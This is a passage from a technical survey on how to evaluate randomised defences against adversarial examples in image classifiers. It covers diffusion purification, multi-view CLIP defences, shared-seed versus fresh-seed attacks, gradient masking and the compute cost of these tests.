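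Dashtbani and colleagues tested random scaling against the Square attack, which tries square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that seem to help. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with changes limited to 12.75/255, the attack succeeded on every image after an average of 115 queries. Random scaling reduced the attack's success rate to 43%, even with up to 10,000 queries per image.

An attacker who knows about the scaling can repeat each query k times and average the scores, which is EOT without gradients. The table shows the attack's success rate with averaging, including against another defence that adds slight random noise to the image.

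| Queries averaged (k) | Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | Input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 57% |
| 10 | 55% | 43% | 83% |
| 25 | 62% | 76% | 97% |
| 50 | 72% | 70% | 93% |
| 100 | 74% | 73% | 84% |

With enough averaging, the attack succeeded against random scaling on more than 70% of images. The successful attacks at k = 100 took about 2,000 queries on average, so the defence still greatly increased the number of queries needed. The success rate against input noise falls at large k, presumably because repeating every query leaves fewer steps within the same query budget.

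Averaging is probably not the best attack. In Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the attacker sees the scaled scores, which all share the same m. Dividing the scores by their Euclidean norm removes m exactly after a single query. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 might be returned as 10, 6 and 2, but in both cases the gap between the first two is half the gap between the first and the last. The attacker could run an ordinary search on the normalised scores as if the defence were not there. If the service returned only probabilities, taking logarithms would recover the same ratios between gaps, unless a large m had rounded the smaller probabilities to zero. The adaptive tests use only averaging, so the true protection against an attacker who sees the scores may be close to zero.

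Dashtbani and colleagues also argue for randomness by breaking a deterministic rival, AAA, which distorts the scores by a fixed rule to send the attacker in the wrong direction. Reversing direction whenever progress stalled raised the attack's success rate against AAA from 46% to 81%. This shows that attackers can learn a fixed distortion, but the scaling also has a fixed structure.

Neither defence hinders attackers who use only the final label. Randomised smoothing does, and Maho and colleagues found that it hinders them more when it uses fewer noisy copies. The three attacks they tested search for the decision boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one. When few copies vote, the labels near the boundary are partly random, so the search ends in the wrong place. More copies give steadier labels, which helps with the certificate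 but also helps these attackers. Fixing the seed would remove the randomness that disrupts their search.

### The number of samples in attack and test

Attackers with access to gradients benefit from more draws. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, explain why with a geometric argument. Let M be the lead of the correct class over its rival in the network drawn at test time. If M changes roughly linearly with the image, a perturbation δ fails when

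‖δ‖₂ < M / (‖∇M‖₂ · cos α)

where α is the angle between δ and the direction that reduces M fastest. (At 90° or more, δ fails at any length.) The attacker computed δ on different draws, so α is above zero. Averaging over more draws during the attack reduces the angle and makes the attack stronger. Salman and colleagues saw the same trend against smoothing, but found no substantial gain beyond 128 draws per step.

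More draws at test time also reduce α, but they shorten the average gradient ∇M, and Däubener and Fischer show that the two effects cancel in expectation. In their experiments, accuracy under attack hardly depended on the number of test draws. For a network with noisy inputs, increasing the number of draws from one to 100 changed accuracy under attack from 40.6% to 39.7%, while clean accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.3%. The largest change in accuracy under attack among the six networks was from 44.7% to 48.0%. These figures come from a single-step attack, and the theory does not apply directly to a majority vote like Cohen and colleagues'.

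Stable average accuracy is consistent with the earlier toy example, because the images that voting helps can balance those it hurts across a dataset. Däubener and Fischer also argue that attackers can never fully cancel the randomness, because the draws at test time vary no matter how many draws the attack uses. But this variation has less effect as the defender averages over more draws, so a large vote removes most of this protection.

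The seed is therefore likely to matter more for MAC, which uses one random view, than for R-TPT or T-VSS, which use 63. Against MAC, a shared-seed attack with good gradients could do much better than a fresh-seed attack.

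## Diffusion purification attacked with shared and with fresh randomness

Diffusion purification makes one cleaned-up copy of each image and classifies that copy, so unlike a multi-view defence, it has no views to compare, weight or drop. It is useful here because two research groups have attacked almost the same purifier with both shared and fresh random draws, and the papers on CLIP defences report no such pair of results. Sharing the draws lowers the purifier's measured accuracy by 30 points or more, and researchers disagree about whether the lost accuracy reflected real robustness.

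### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from images. It can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such a model to clean up a picture that may be under attack. It first mixes the image x with random noise n:

x_noisy = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · n, where n ~ N(0, I)

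The constant ᾱ sets how much of the image remains. The model then removes the noise in small steps, usually 100 for CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The designers hoped the noise would mask the attacker's perturbation and the model would restore a natural image without it.

In the standard procedure, DDPM, every denoising step also adds a little new noise. The random draws ξ therefore include the initial noise and the noise added at each step. A variant called DDIM denoises deterministically, so the initial noise is its only random draw.

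Liu and Wei measured how far CIFAR-10 images were from the clean original at each stage of purification. Converted to a typical change per colour value, the distance was about 5 out of 255 for the attacked image, 41 after noise was added and 17 after denoising, so the purified image was further from the original than the attacked one. The random noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as small changes to the input did, which makes purification an extreme case among random defences.

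### Results for the same purifier under both regimes

Liu and Wei attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images with 40 PGD steps, using 15 draws per step for EOT. They computed full gradients through the purifier on CIFAR-10 but used BPDA on ImageNet, where full gradients were too computationally demanding.

| Random draws | CIFAR-10, 8/255, full gradients | ImageNet, 4/255, BPDA |
|---|---|---|
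| No attack | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Single-seed transfer | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| Fresh, one draw per step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Fresh, 15 draws per step | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Shared | 23.7% | 29.5% |

A perturbation tuned to one seed did little harm under another, especially on ImageNet. With shared draws, the attack removed most of the accuracy left after EOT on CIFAR-10 and half of it on ImageNet.

Liu and colleagues independently came up with the same shared-seed test. Their CIFAR-10 purifier used the same original diffusion model and the same type of classifier, and had nearly the same clean accuracy (85.9%). Their attack was considerably stronger with both shared and fresh randomness.

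| Random draws | Liu and Wei | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, one draw per step | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Fresh, 15 or 10 draws per step | 59.3% | 47.3% |
| Shared | 23.7% | 16.8% |

Step size probably explains much of the difference. Liu and Wei took 40 steps of a thirtieth of the budget each, which allows a total movement of 1.3 times the budget. Liu and colleagues took 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each, which allows five times the budget. Small steps limit the attack especially with fresh draws, because noisy gradients make successive steps partly cancel. Liu and Wei's distance measurements fit this explanation. Their EOT perturbations had a typical size of about 5.5 colour levels within a budget of 8, compared with 4.6 for plain random noise within the same budget.

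When Liu and colleagues increased their attack to 200 steps with 20 draws per step, accuracy fell again, from 47.3% to 41.0%. Fresh-seed results for nearly the same defence therefore range from 72% to 41%, depending mainly on the attack.

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers that knew only part of the noise. Knowing the initial noise lowered accuracy by 2 points, to 45.4%, and knowing the noise from the denoising steps lowered it by 12 points, to 35.3%. Knowing both lowered it by 30 points. When the attacker knew only one part, the other was apparently random enough to make many perturbations fail. The DDIM version lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise, which is its only source of randomness.

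### What survives when the attacker knows the noise

Liu and Wei divide a random defence's measured accuracy under attack into two parts:

Robust[f] = Robust[f with ξ_attack = ξ_test] + Residual[ξ_test, ξ_attack]

They call the shared-seed term "bona fide robustness" and attribute the residual to gradient masking. For EOT on CIFAR-10 this gives 59.3 = 23.7 + 35.6. The residual is defined as whatever is left over, so the sum would hold whether or not the 35.6 points really come from gradient masking.

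The evidence for the shared-seed term is good. With the noise fixed, purification brings similar images closer together. Liu and Wei found that it shrank small random perturbations to 23% of their original length on average. A change of 8/255 would then reach the classifier as roughly 2/255, and the classifier still gets many images right after a change that small. Shared-seed accuracy can therefore be predicted by counting the images that the bare classifier would still get right after the reduced perturbation.

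| Purifier on CIFAR-10 | Predicted | Measured, shared seed |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDIM | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| DDPM without the initial noise | 40.9% | 34.9% |

The prediction needs no gradients through the purifier, so its rough agreement with the attack results suggests that poor gradients did not inflate the shared-seed scores by much. The method looks less reliable on ImageNet, where it predicts 42% accuracy for a DDPM purifier although the BPDA attack had already reduced accuracy to 29.5%. But the clean accuracies in those two experiments differ by five points, so the purifiers may not be identical.

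### Attack directions and the cap model

To explain the residual, Liu and Wei compared the directions of different perturbations of the same image. Perturbations computed under two different seeds had an average correlation of 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction. EOT perturbations had an average correlation of 0.17 with those computed for a single seed. Unrelated directions in an image with 3,072 colour values typically have a correlation within 0.02 of zero, so the perturbations for different seeds are related, but only weakly.

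Their hyperspherical cap model connects these correlations to accuracy. Suppose that, for a given image and seed, the class scores change quickly only along one adversarial direction, and that the label changes once a perturbation reaches a distance γ along it. A perturbation of length ε that has correlation ρ with this direction then succeeds when

ρ > γ / ε

Successful attack directions form a cap on a sphere, centred on the adversarial direction. The model rests on three assumptions: adversarial directions are rare, so a random direction hardly changes the scores; moving along the adversarial direction crosses the decision boundary exactly once; and the budget is small enough for the scores to change almost linearly. Each seed has its own cap, so a perturbation computed on other draws works only if it happens to fall inside the cap of the seed used at test time.

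Liu and Wei gradually turned random perturbations towards the adversarial direction on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the path, as expected for a cap with a sharp edge. On the purifier, the residual fell as the correlation rose, but all their fresh-seed attacks had correlations below 0.2, so they have no data between 0.2 and 1. They acknowledge that EOT with many more samples might achieve a higher correlation and lower accuracy.

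A rough calculation suggests that the EOT attack could be improved. Suppose each seed's best direction is the sum of a part common to all seeds and an independent part. A correlation of 0.08 between seeds then implies that the common part would have a correlation of about √0.08, or 0.29, with every seed, compared with only 0.17 for EOT. In the cap model, an image with γ/ε = 0.25 would withstand the EOT perturbation but not the common part. Real perturbations are not simple sums like this, so 0.29 is only a guide.

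A low correlation also doesn't prove that an attack fails to transfer. Liu and Wei show that one cap can contain up to (ε/γ)² directions at right angles to each other. With γ/ε = 0.25, 16 perturbations can all succeed with zero correlation between them.

Liu and Wei also argue that EOT is a transfer attack, because it optimises against an average over many draws and is then tested on a single draw. That is true, but an attacker who cannot know the next draw has no better target, since the chance of success on an unknown draw is itself an average over draws. Some of the mismatch they measure therefore comes from the attacker not knowing the draw, which is an advantage for the defender. The defender had the same advantage in the earlier toy example, because no perturbation worked under all three transforms.

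### One perturbation against 128 sets of noise

Liu and colleagues take the more favourable view of randomness. They drew 128 complete sets of noise, gave them all to the attacker and looked for one perturbation that would work against every set. The attacker averaged the gradients over the 128 sets and took a single FGSM step. Liu and colleagues then scaled this perturbation up to 16/255 and plotted the classifier's loss on 128 images.

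The loss rose steeply when the attacker had used the exact noise that the purifier later used, but only moderately for the perturbation aimed at all 128 sets. Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness improves robustness even against an attacker who knows every possible draw, and that this challenges the idea that one direction works against all noise.

The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. A single gradient step shows which way the average loss rises at the clean image, but a perturbation that succeeds under most noise draws may lie elsewhere within the budget. PGD takes many steps for this reason. The test also measured loss rather than accuracy, and a moderate increase in loss could still change many labels. The experiment does show that knowing the exact noise makes the attacker's first step much more effective, which fits the low correlations that Liu and Wei found.

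A long PGD attack on the same 128 sets would be more informative. The average over fixed sets is a deterministic function, so sampling noise could not weaken the attack. If the optimisation went well, accuracy on those 128 sets would tend to be at or below the true fresh-seed accuracy, because the attacker can exploit their quirks. Accuracy on newly drawn noise would be at or above it. A small gap between the two measurements would nearly settle the question for this purifier.

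### Why another experiment found 67% with a fixed seed

The method used to compute gradients can affect measured robustness as much as the seed does. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with 200 PGD steps, 20 draws per step and a budget of 8/255. DiffPure's designers had computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. With those gradients, Lee and Kim measured 74.4% robust accuracy. They then replaced the long denoising process in the attack with a shorter one that removes the same total noise and that they could differentiate directly. Accuracy fell to 46.8%. Both attacks used fresh draws, so the seed does not explain the 28-point difference.

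Other strong fresh-seed attacks on DiffPure give similar results. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% robust accuracy, and Liu and colleagues measured 48.9% with 200 steps and 20 draws. But AutoAttack left 63.6% in Lee and Kim's tests, partly because it tends to count chance errors as successes.

BPDA was weaker still, leaving DiffPure with 81.5% accuracy. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, kept 75.6% under BPDA but only 24.1% under direct gradients. Liu and Wei's ImageNet results, which all rely on BPDA, are therefore loose upper bounds. With direct gradients and only 20 steps, Lee and Kim reduced DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet to 38.7%, about 20 points below Liu and Wei's fresh-seed result for a similar purifier and the same budget.

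This helps explain a result from Lucas and colleagues that seems to contradict the others. They made DiffPure repeat a fixed cycle of noise seeds and attacked it with AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD. Accuracy was 67% with one seed, 83% with two and 88% with fresh noise. Since one seed kept about three quarters of the original robustness, they concluded that most of the robustness comes from deterministic denoising. By contrast, in tests by Liu and Wei, and by Liu and colleagues, sharing the noise left 40% or less of the accuracy measured with EOT.

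Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code, whose adjoint gradients Lee and Kim later found to be much too weak. Weak gradients would inflate both scores. The 88% is far above the 46.8% from Lee and Kim's better attack with fresh noise, so the 67% for one seed is probably also much too high.

The single seed may also have left part of the defence random. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component and reset the seed for that noise. But *DiffBreak*, a 2024 study by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, gives equations in which the denoising process also adds random noise. It is unclear whether resetting the seed fixed this later noise too. If it didn't, the one-seed test was not a full shared-seed attack. In Liu and colleagues' test, knowing the initial noise alone made only a two-point difference, so the 21-point drop from 88% to 67% suggests that the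 reset may have fixed some of the later noise. But Liu and colleagues' attack averaged ten draws, and a weaker attack could gain more from knowing the initial noise.

The most suspicious result is that three alternating seeds were already as robust as unlimited fresh noise. An attacker who knows that the defence uses only three noise patterns can average the gradients over all three at every step, with no sampling error. An attack that did no better against three patterns than against unlimited ones was probably disrupted by even this small amount of randomness. The adaptive version of PGD adjusts its step size according to whether the loss has improved, and changing the noise between steps would interfere with that check.

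### Which regime measures robustness?

A real attacker usually doesn't know the seed, so accuracy measured with a shared seed understates how often a competent attacker would fail on a single attempt. Liu and Wei attribute all the remaining accuracy to gradient masking, which assumes that keeping the seed secret provides no protection.

As a diagnostic, however, the shared-seed test is much easier to trust, because random noise can't mask a poor optimiser. Fresh-seed attacks on purification take a lot of compute, which encourages researchers to stop them early. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics cards to attack 1,024 ImageNet images with 200 steps and 20 draws. Accuracy was 35.3% under that attack, compared with 46.9% under one with 20 steps and ten draws. *NADD* (2026), which presents a more recent purification defence, still uses only 20 attack steps on ImageNet,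 though it uses 200 on CIFAR-10.

Even with enough computing power, averaging gradients may not be the best fresh-seed attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that different draws can push the perturbation in incompatible directions. Suppose one perturbation works on 60% of draws, a very different one works on the other 40%, and anything halfway between them works on none. Averaging the losses can lead the attacker to the halfway perturbation, even though targeting only the larger group would succeed 60% of the time. Their attack looks for the largest group of draws that share a weakness and targets that group.

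On DiffPure with a budget of 4/255, Wang and colleagues' attack lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 69.8% under PGD with EOT to 66.6%, so conflicting gradients seem to explain only a little of the gap between regimes. They also found that at 8/255, 46.3% of images were classified correctly in some of ten purifications of the same attacked image and incorrectly in others. A stronger attack might make many of these images fail every time, but at least against this attack, the outcome often depended on the random draw.

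That protection weakens when the attacker can try again. In the tests at 4/255, the defended model classified only 35.2% of images correctly all ten times under Wang and colleagues' attack, and only 76.6% without an attack. Kassis and colleagues, who used up to 128 draws per step and corrected errors in earlier gradient code, report robustness below 17.2% when they allow for repeated attempts. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case figure of 14.1% after 100 PGD steps, on 64 images and with a purifier weakened to nine denoising steps. These results can't replace the 41.0% that Liu and colleagues measured for a single attempt, because repeated attempts are a harder test of the defence.

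For the CIFAR-10 purifier that both groups tested, the fresh-seed result of 41.0% is an upper bound on true accuracy against one fresh-seed attempt. The shared-seed result of 16.8% is approximately a lower bound, provided the shared-seed attack was close to optimal. The true accuracy is probably well below 41%, given how much every improvement in the attack has lowered the fresh-seed figure, but nothing published so far shows that it is as low as 17%.

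### How far this applies to 64 views

DiffPure classifies one randomly purified image, whereas R-TPT and T-VSS combine 64 views, 63 of them random. Averaging over views should make the attacker's gradient depend less on the seed, as with randomised smoothing.

The correlation between seeds gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose a defence gives equal weight to K random views, and the gradients of any two views have a correlation of ρ. The average gradients from two independent sets of K views then have a correlation of

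r = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The table uses ρ = 0.08, the correlation between Liu and Wei's finished perturbations, as a stand-in for the correlation between gradients.

| Random views averaged (K) | Correlation between two independent sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 0.85 |

Even if two CLIP views had as little in common as two runs of a diffusion purifier, a perturbation tuned to one set of 64 views would point in nearly the right direction for the next set. Defences that average this many views should therefore not show the large gap between shared and fresh seeds found in purification. The formula doesn't account for R-TPT and T-VSS adapting to each image and using unequal weights, so 0.85 may be too high for them.

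Two experiments averaged several purifications of each image, which makes purification more like a multi-view defence. Lee and Kim combined up to 40 runs. With a stronger noise setting, this raised clean accuracy by 8.2 points but left robust accuracy under PGD with EOT about the same. Kassis and colleagues found that a majority vote improved robustness against attacks with an ordinary perturbation budget. The results are compatible because Kassis and colleagues allowed for repeated attempts, and a vote makes a chance error less likely on each attempt. They then defeated the vote with smooth perturbations spread over many neighbouring pixels. They contrast these with norm-bounded attacks, so that result isn't directly comparable with those at 8/255.

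The robustness that purification retains under a shared seed may not carry over to multi-view augmentation either. It seems to come from the diffusion model shrinking small differences between images, and cropping, flipping or rotating an image does not shrink a perturbation in this way.

The adaptive attacks on CLIP with ViT-B/16 agree with this. They left at most 7.2% accuracy, so keeping the views secret can't have preserved much. The formula would also help to interpret a shared-seed test of T-VSS on ResNet-50. Knowing the 63 random views should help a good attacker only a little, so a large drop in accuracy would suggest that noisy gradients had weakened the original seven-step attack.

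## How to test a defence that redraws its views

Papers on test-time defences for CLIP usually compute their attacks on the undefended model, which Malik and colleagues describe as the standard white-box setting. Attacking the whole defence is harder, and when accuracy stays high, the evaluator has to find out whether the defence worked or the attack was faulty. Carlini and colleagues wrote a long checklist for this. They warn against following it blindly, since a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, but most of its advice applies directly to defences that use random views.

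### Attack a fixed version first

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing the attack with the randomness fixed to a single value. If the attack fails even then, it probably contains a mistake. The evaluator has to fix every random draw, not only the ones that produce the views.

Once the defence has no randomness left, the usual checks for gradient masking work again. These include comparing a many-step attack with a single-step one and confirming that a larger attack budget never raises accuracy. ATAC's results under ordinary PGD would have failed the second check.

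How far accuracy should fall depends on the defence. Ordinary CLIP has almost no robustness, so the accuracy of a multi-view defence built on it should fall to near zero unless something in the defence shrinks the perturbation. A defence built on an adversarially trained network may keep 50% or more. The accuracy of the same network without the defence, under an equally strong attack, is therefore a better baseline than zero.

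If the attack fails against the fixed version, the evaluator can remove the selection rule and the adaptation, then attack a plain average of the fixed views. Carlini and colleagues advise trying any new attack on a defence that is known to be broken. R-TPT on ViT-B/16 would suit this purpose, because Jang and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to at most 2.1% on the two datasets they tried. An attack that leaves it with 30% accuracy under the same settings isn't ready to use on a new defence.

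### Restore the randomness in stages

Carlini and colleagues suggest bringing the randomness back slowly once the attack succeeds on the fixed version, and checking that attack success begins to fall. For multi-view defences, the evaluator could prepare M sets of random draws, give them all to the attacker and have the defence pick one at random. The evaluator can then raise M from 1 to 2, 8 and 32 before letting the defence make new draws without limit.

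The attacker can compute the exact average gradient over all M sets, so these stages have no sampling error. Against a perfect attacker, expected accuracy cannot fall as M grows, because one perturbation has to work against more sets. A steep rise between one set and two is possible, but it is a reason to check the optimiser. In the DiffPure test by Lucas and colleagues, accuracy jumped from 67% to 83% at this point, and the attack was using poor gradients.

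The final stage is the fresh-seed attack with EOT. Its strength depends mainly on the number of steps and the number of draws per step, and the evaluator should raise both until accuracy stops falling. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks on deterministic networks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255. They suggest doubling the number of steps as a test and note that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

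The number of draws per step also needs to be raised until accuracy levels off. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on another random defence, reports PGD results with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. At a budget of 1/255, going from 10 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. At 8/255, accuracy fell by roughly 13 points between 5 draws and 10, and by another 6.3 points between 10 and 20, so 20 draws were probably still too few. Some papers on purification use 200 steps with 20 draws on CIFAR-10, a setting that *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) takes from Lee and Kim. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is enough for a particular defence only if accuracy has stopped falling by then.

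Even when accuracy stays flat as the number of draws per step increases, a different kind of attack may lower it. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversarially trained network that adds random noise to its internal features and takes a vote over 100 samples. Its accuracy was 54.0% under standard PGD and 54.6% under PGD with 100 draws per step, so the extra draws did not strengthen the attack. However, a combination of six attacks with different losses reduced accuracy to about 51%.

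An evaluation should report both the fresh-seed and shared-seed results, because the second helps to interpret the first. If the two are close, keeping the seed secret contributes little, and noise is probably not weakening the fresh-seed attack much. For example, Croce and colleagues measured 58.4% accuracy under EOT and 56.4% with the seed fixed for a defence that uses random views. A wide gap, like the one for diffusion purification, leaves open whether the randomness protects the images or only disrupts the attack.

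### Gradients through selection and adaptation

Selecting views and adapting to them both complicate the gradient. Croce and colleagues met similar problems in nine defences that optimise something at test time, such as the image or the network's internal activations. Their solutions differed from case to case:

- One defence adds corrections to the network's activations. Its designers thought an adaptive attack infeasible. Croce and colleagues let the defence compute its corrections, treated them as constants and took the gradient of the final prediction. With the same 20 steps of PGD, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%.
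- Another defence adjusts the image until the network responds similarly to two altered copies of it. Here the attack averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the last one, and accuracy fell to 3.7%.
- A third defence takes 20 optimisation steps from a random start. The attackers computed their perturbations on a version with only five steps and tested them on the full one.
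- In a purification defence, the designers had used BPDA although every step was differentiable. Exact gradients and 200 draws per step reduced accuracy from 69.7% to 33.7%, with only ten attack steps.

The first of these methods would be easy to apply to T-VSS and R-TPT. The attacker would run the adaptation normally, then hold the feature correction or the tuned prompt constant on the backward pass to avoid the near-zero slope of the optimiser step. The attacker can keep the view weights in the gradient because they are smooth, but would need to replace a rule that drops a view with a smooth substitute or treat it as fixed for that step. No one method is sure to be the strongest, so the evaluator should compute perturbations with several of them and test them all on the complete defence.

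The table gives the results for all nine defences. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except for the activation defence, where it was 2/255. The fourth column shows the accuracy of the same network without the defence.

| What the defence does | Reported | Re-tested | Without the defence | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
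| Corrects internal activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Lowers confidence across all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the current label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes two altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Repairs the image in one step, using a second network | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Removes signs of attack found by a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
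| Restores consistency between random views | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it, ten times over | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% for the activation defence when they reproduced an attack that ignores the defence. The defence's designers had reported about 50%.

None of the five defences built on a robust network improved on it, and four made it slightly worse. The last defence in the table added 33.7 points to an ordinary network, but adversarial training can achieve more and take a fraction of the time to run. The two defences based on agreement between altered copies most resemble multi-view defences. One gained less than four points over an undefended network and the other lost a point, at several hundred times the inference time.

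Croce and colleagues draw six recommendations from these cases. Evaluators should transfer attacks from the undefended network, including perturbations that raised the loss without changing the label, because the defended network may still misclassify those images. They should run black-box attacks on the network with and without the defence to see whether it helps. They should also attack the full defence with a strong version of PGD, using several losses and restarts, and try different BPDA approximations where gradients fail. For random defences, they should use EOT or fix the seed at each attack step. Finally, they should design an attack for the particular defence. An attack designed this way needs more work if it does worse than one that ignores the defence, as happened in two of the original papers.

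### One lucky error is not a successful attack

A random defence can misclassify an image by chance, so a single error is weak evidence that a perturbation works. Suppose a perturbation changes the label on 10% of draws, and the attack checks for an error after each of 100 steps and stops at the first one. It will almost certainly stop early. When the evaluator tests the image with new draws, the defence classifies it correctly 90% of the time and looks robust, although a longer search might have found a much better perturbation.

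Liu and colleagues found this fault in AutoAttack's "Rand" version, which is meant for random defences. It counts a perturbation as successful after one wrong answer. The DiffPure paper had already noted that accuracy was sometimes higher under this version than under the version for deterministic networks. Liu and colleagues changed the code to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. The table compares the results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with those of 20-step PGD using ten draws per step.

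| Purifier | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, corrected | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.1% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| DDPM version | 57.8% | 46.9% | 48.6% |
| DDIM version | 50.2% | 40.6% | 44.7% |

The correction lowered the measured accuracy of the unchanged defences by 6 to 11 points. But the corrected AutoAttack was still not much better than a well-designed PGD attack, and on the DDPM purifier it took nearly 25 hours, about five times as long.

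### Counting failures over many restarts

Evaluators usually run an attack from several random starting points and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each image by its worst result in this way, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works. For a random defence, the same rule can count chance errors as successful attacks and make the defence look worse than it is.

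The effect is the same as when an attacker keeps resubmitting one image. A defence that is right on 95% of draws, whatever the attacker does, has a 60% chance of being right on all ten restarts with new draws. With five different attacks and ten restarts each, the chance falls to 8%, so measured accuracy collapses even though none of the attacks works.

Addepalli and colleagues noticed this problem in their own defence, which rejects an image when the vote is unclear. They point out that even a clean image would be rejected if someone submitted it often enough. They therefore used a fixed set of noise vectors for any series of attacks on one image. Accuracy then fell only from 54.61% with one run of PGD to 54.57% with ten.

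With fixed noise, a restart can lower the score only by finding a perturbation that does more damage under that noise. If the attacker also optimises against this noise, the score applies to the shared-seed case. If the optimiser does not see the noise, a smaller bias remains, because choosing the most damaging of many perturbations on a few draws favours those that happened to do well on those draws.

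Using separate draws for choosing and scoring removes this bias. Let a range over all the perturbed images found for x, including x itself. The evaluator first chooses

a* = argmin_a (1/S) Σₛ 1[ g(a; ξₛ) = y ]

where 1[·] is 1 if the label is right and 0 if not, and S might be 20 as in Liu and colleagues' correction. The final score for the image is the share of correct answers on R new draws:

(1/R) Σᵣ 1[ g(a*; ξ′ᵣ) = y ]

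Averaging this score over the images gives accuracy against a single attempt. If the attacker can try again, the evaluator should separately report the chance of surviving N attempts.

### Checking for masked gradients with a grid search

Comparing PGD with a gradient-free attack, a common check for gradient masking, is unreliable for random defences. Carlini and colleagues note that randomness is the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail, so both attacks could be weak.

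*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a randomised CIFAR-10 classifier had 81.8% accuracy under the gradient-free Square attack and 76.6% under AutoAttack's random version, which uses gradients. The paper treats the lower accuracy under AutoAttack as a sign that the gradients are informative. But perturbations computed on a different network, a ResNet-50, reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack had access to the defended network, so it should have done at least as well. The paper acknowledges that a stronger adaptive attack may reduce accuracy further.

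Lucas and colleagues propose a check that works on a version of the defence with its seed fixed. They choose between one and six perpendicular directions in the space of possible images and search only the small region that these directions span:

1. Lay a grid over the region, with B values along each of the K directions, and classify every point within the budget. There are at most Bᴷ points.
2. Classify the same number of randomly chosen points.
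3. Run PGD confined to the same region, with 1, 10 or 20 restarts.
4. Compare which images each search managed to break.

If the grid finds adversarial images that PGD misses, the gradients are failing to lead PGD to them. Lucas and colleagues tested this on k-winners-take-all, the network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. The table shows the share of vulnerable images that each search found, where an image counts as vulnerable if any search succeeded on it.

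| Search | Undefended network | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, 1 run | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 runs | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 runs | 100% | 91% |

On the undefended network, ten runs of PGD found every vulnerable image. On k-winners-take-all, a single run missed more than a third of the vulnerable images, and 20 runs still found fewer than the grid did. The difference was largest with six directions, where the grid found all the vulnerable images and 20 runs of PGD found 83%.

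This check can reveal masking but cannot rule it out, because six directions cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The check also needs the fixed seed. With fresh random draws, a search over half a million points would produce hundreds of chance errors even if the defence failed on only one draw in a thousand.

For a 64-view defence, the amount of computation rises quickly. Six directions with nine values each give 531,441 points, or 34 million encoded views per image. Two directions with 51 values each need only about 166,000 encoded views, and one of the two could be the direction of the best perturbation that PGD has found.

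### What the test costs

Suppose the defence uses 64 views, and the attack takes 100 steps with ten draws per step. One run on one image then needs

100 × 10 × 64 = 64,000

forward passes through the image encoder and the same number of backward passes. The table compares this with other attacks, assuming for illustration that the hardware can process 1,000 pairs of forward and backward passes per second.

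| Attack | Pairs of passes per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, 100 steps | 100 | 2 minutes |
| Shared seed, 100 steps | 6,400 | 1.8 hours |
| Fresh seed, 100 steps, 10 draws | 64,000 | 18 hours |
| Fresh seed, 1,000 steps, 10 draws | 640,000 | 7.4 days |

Five restarts multiply these figures by five. Scoring the result of each restart with 20 evaluations, and the chosen perturbation with another 20, takes 7,680 forward passes, about 1% of the compute used by the five 100-step fresh-seed runs.

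T-VSS and R-TPT adapt the features or the prompt after encoding the views, so differentiating the adaptation needs no extra passes through the image encoder, though R-TPT does need them through the text encoder. A counterattack such as MAC's takes more computation to differentiate exactly, because it runs its own gradient steps through the image encoder. Storing the intermediate results for 64 views may also take too much memory. Liu and colleagues solved this problem for purification by recomputing those results during the backward pass, which adds roughly one forward pass per view.

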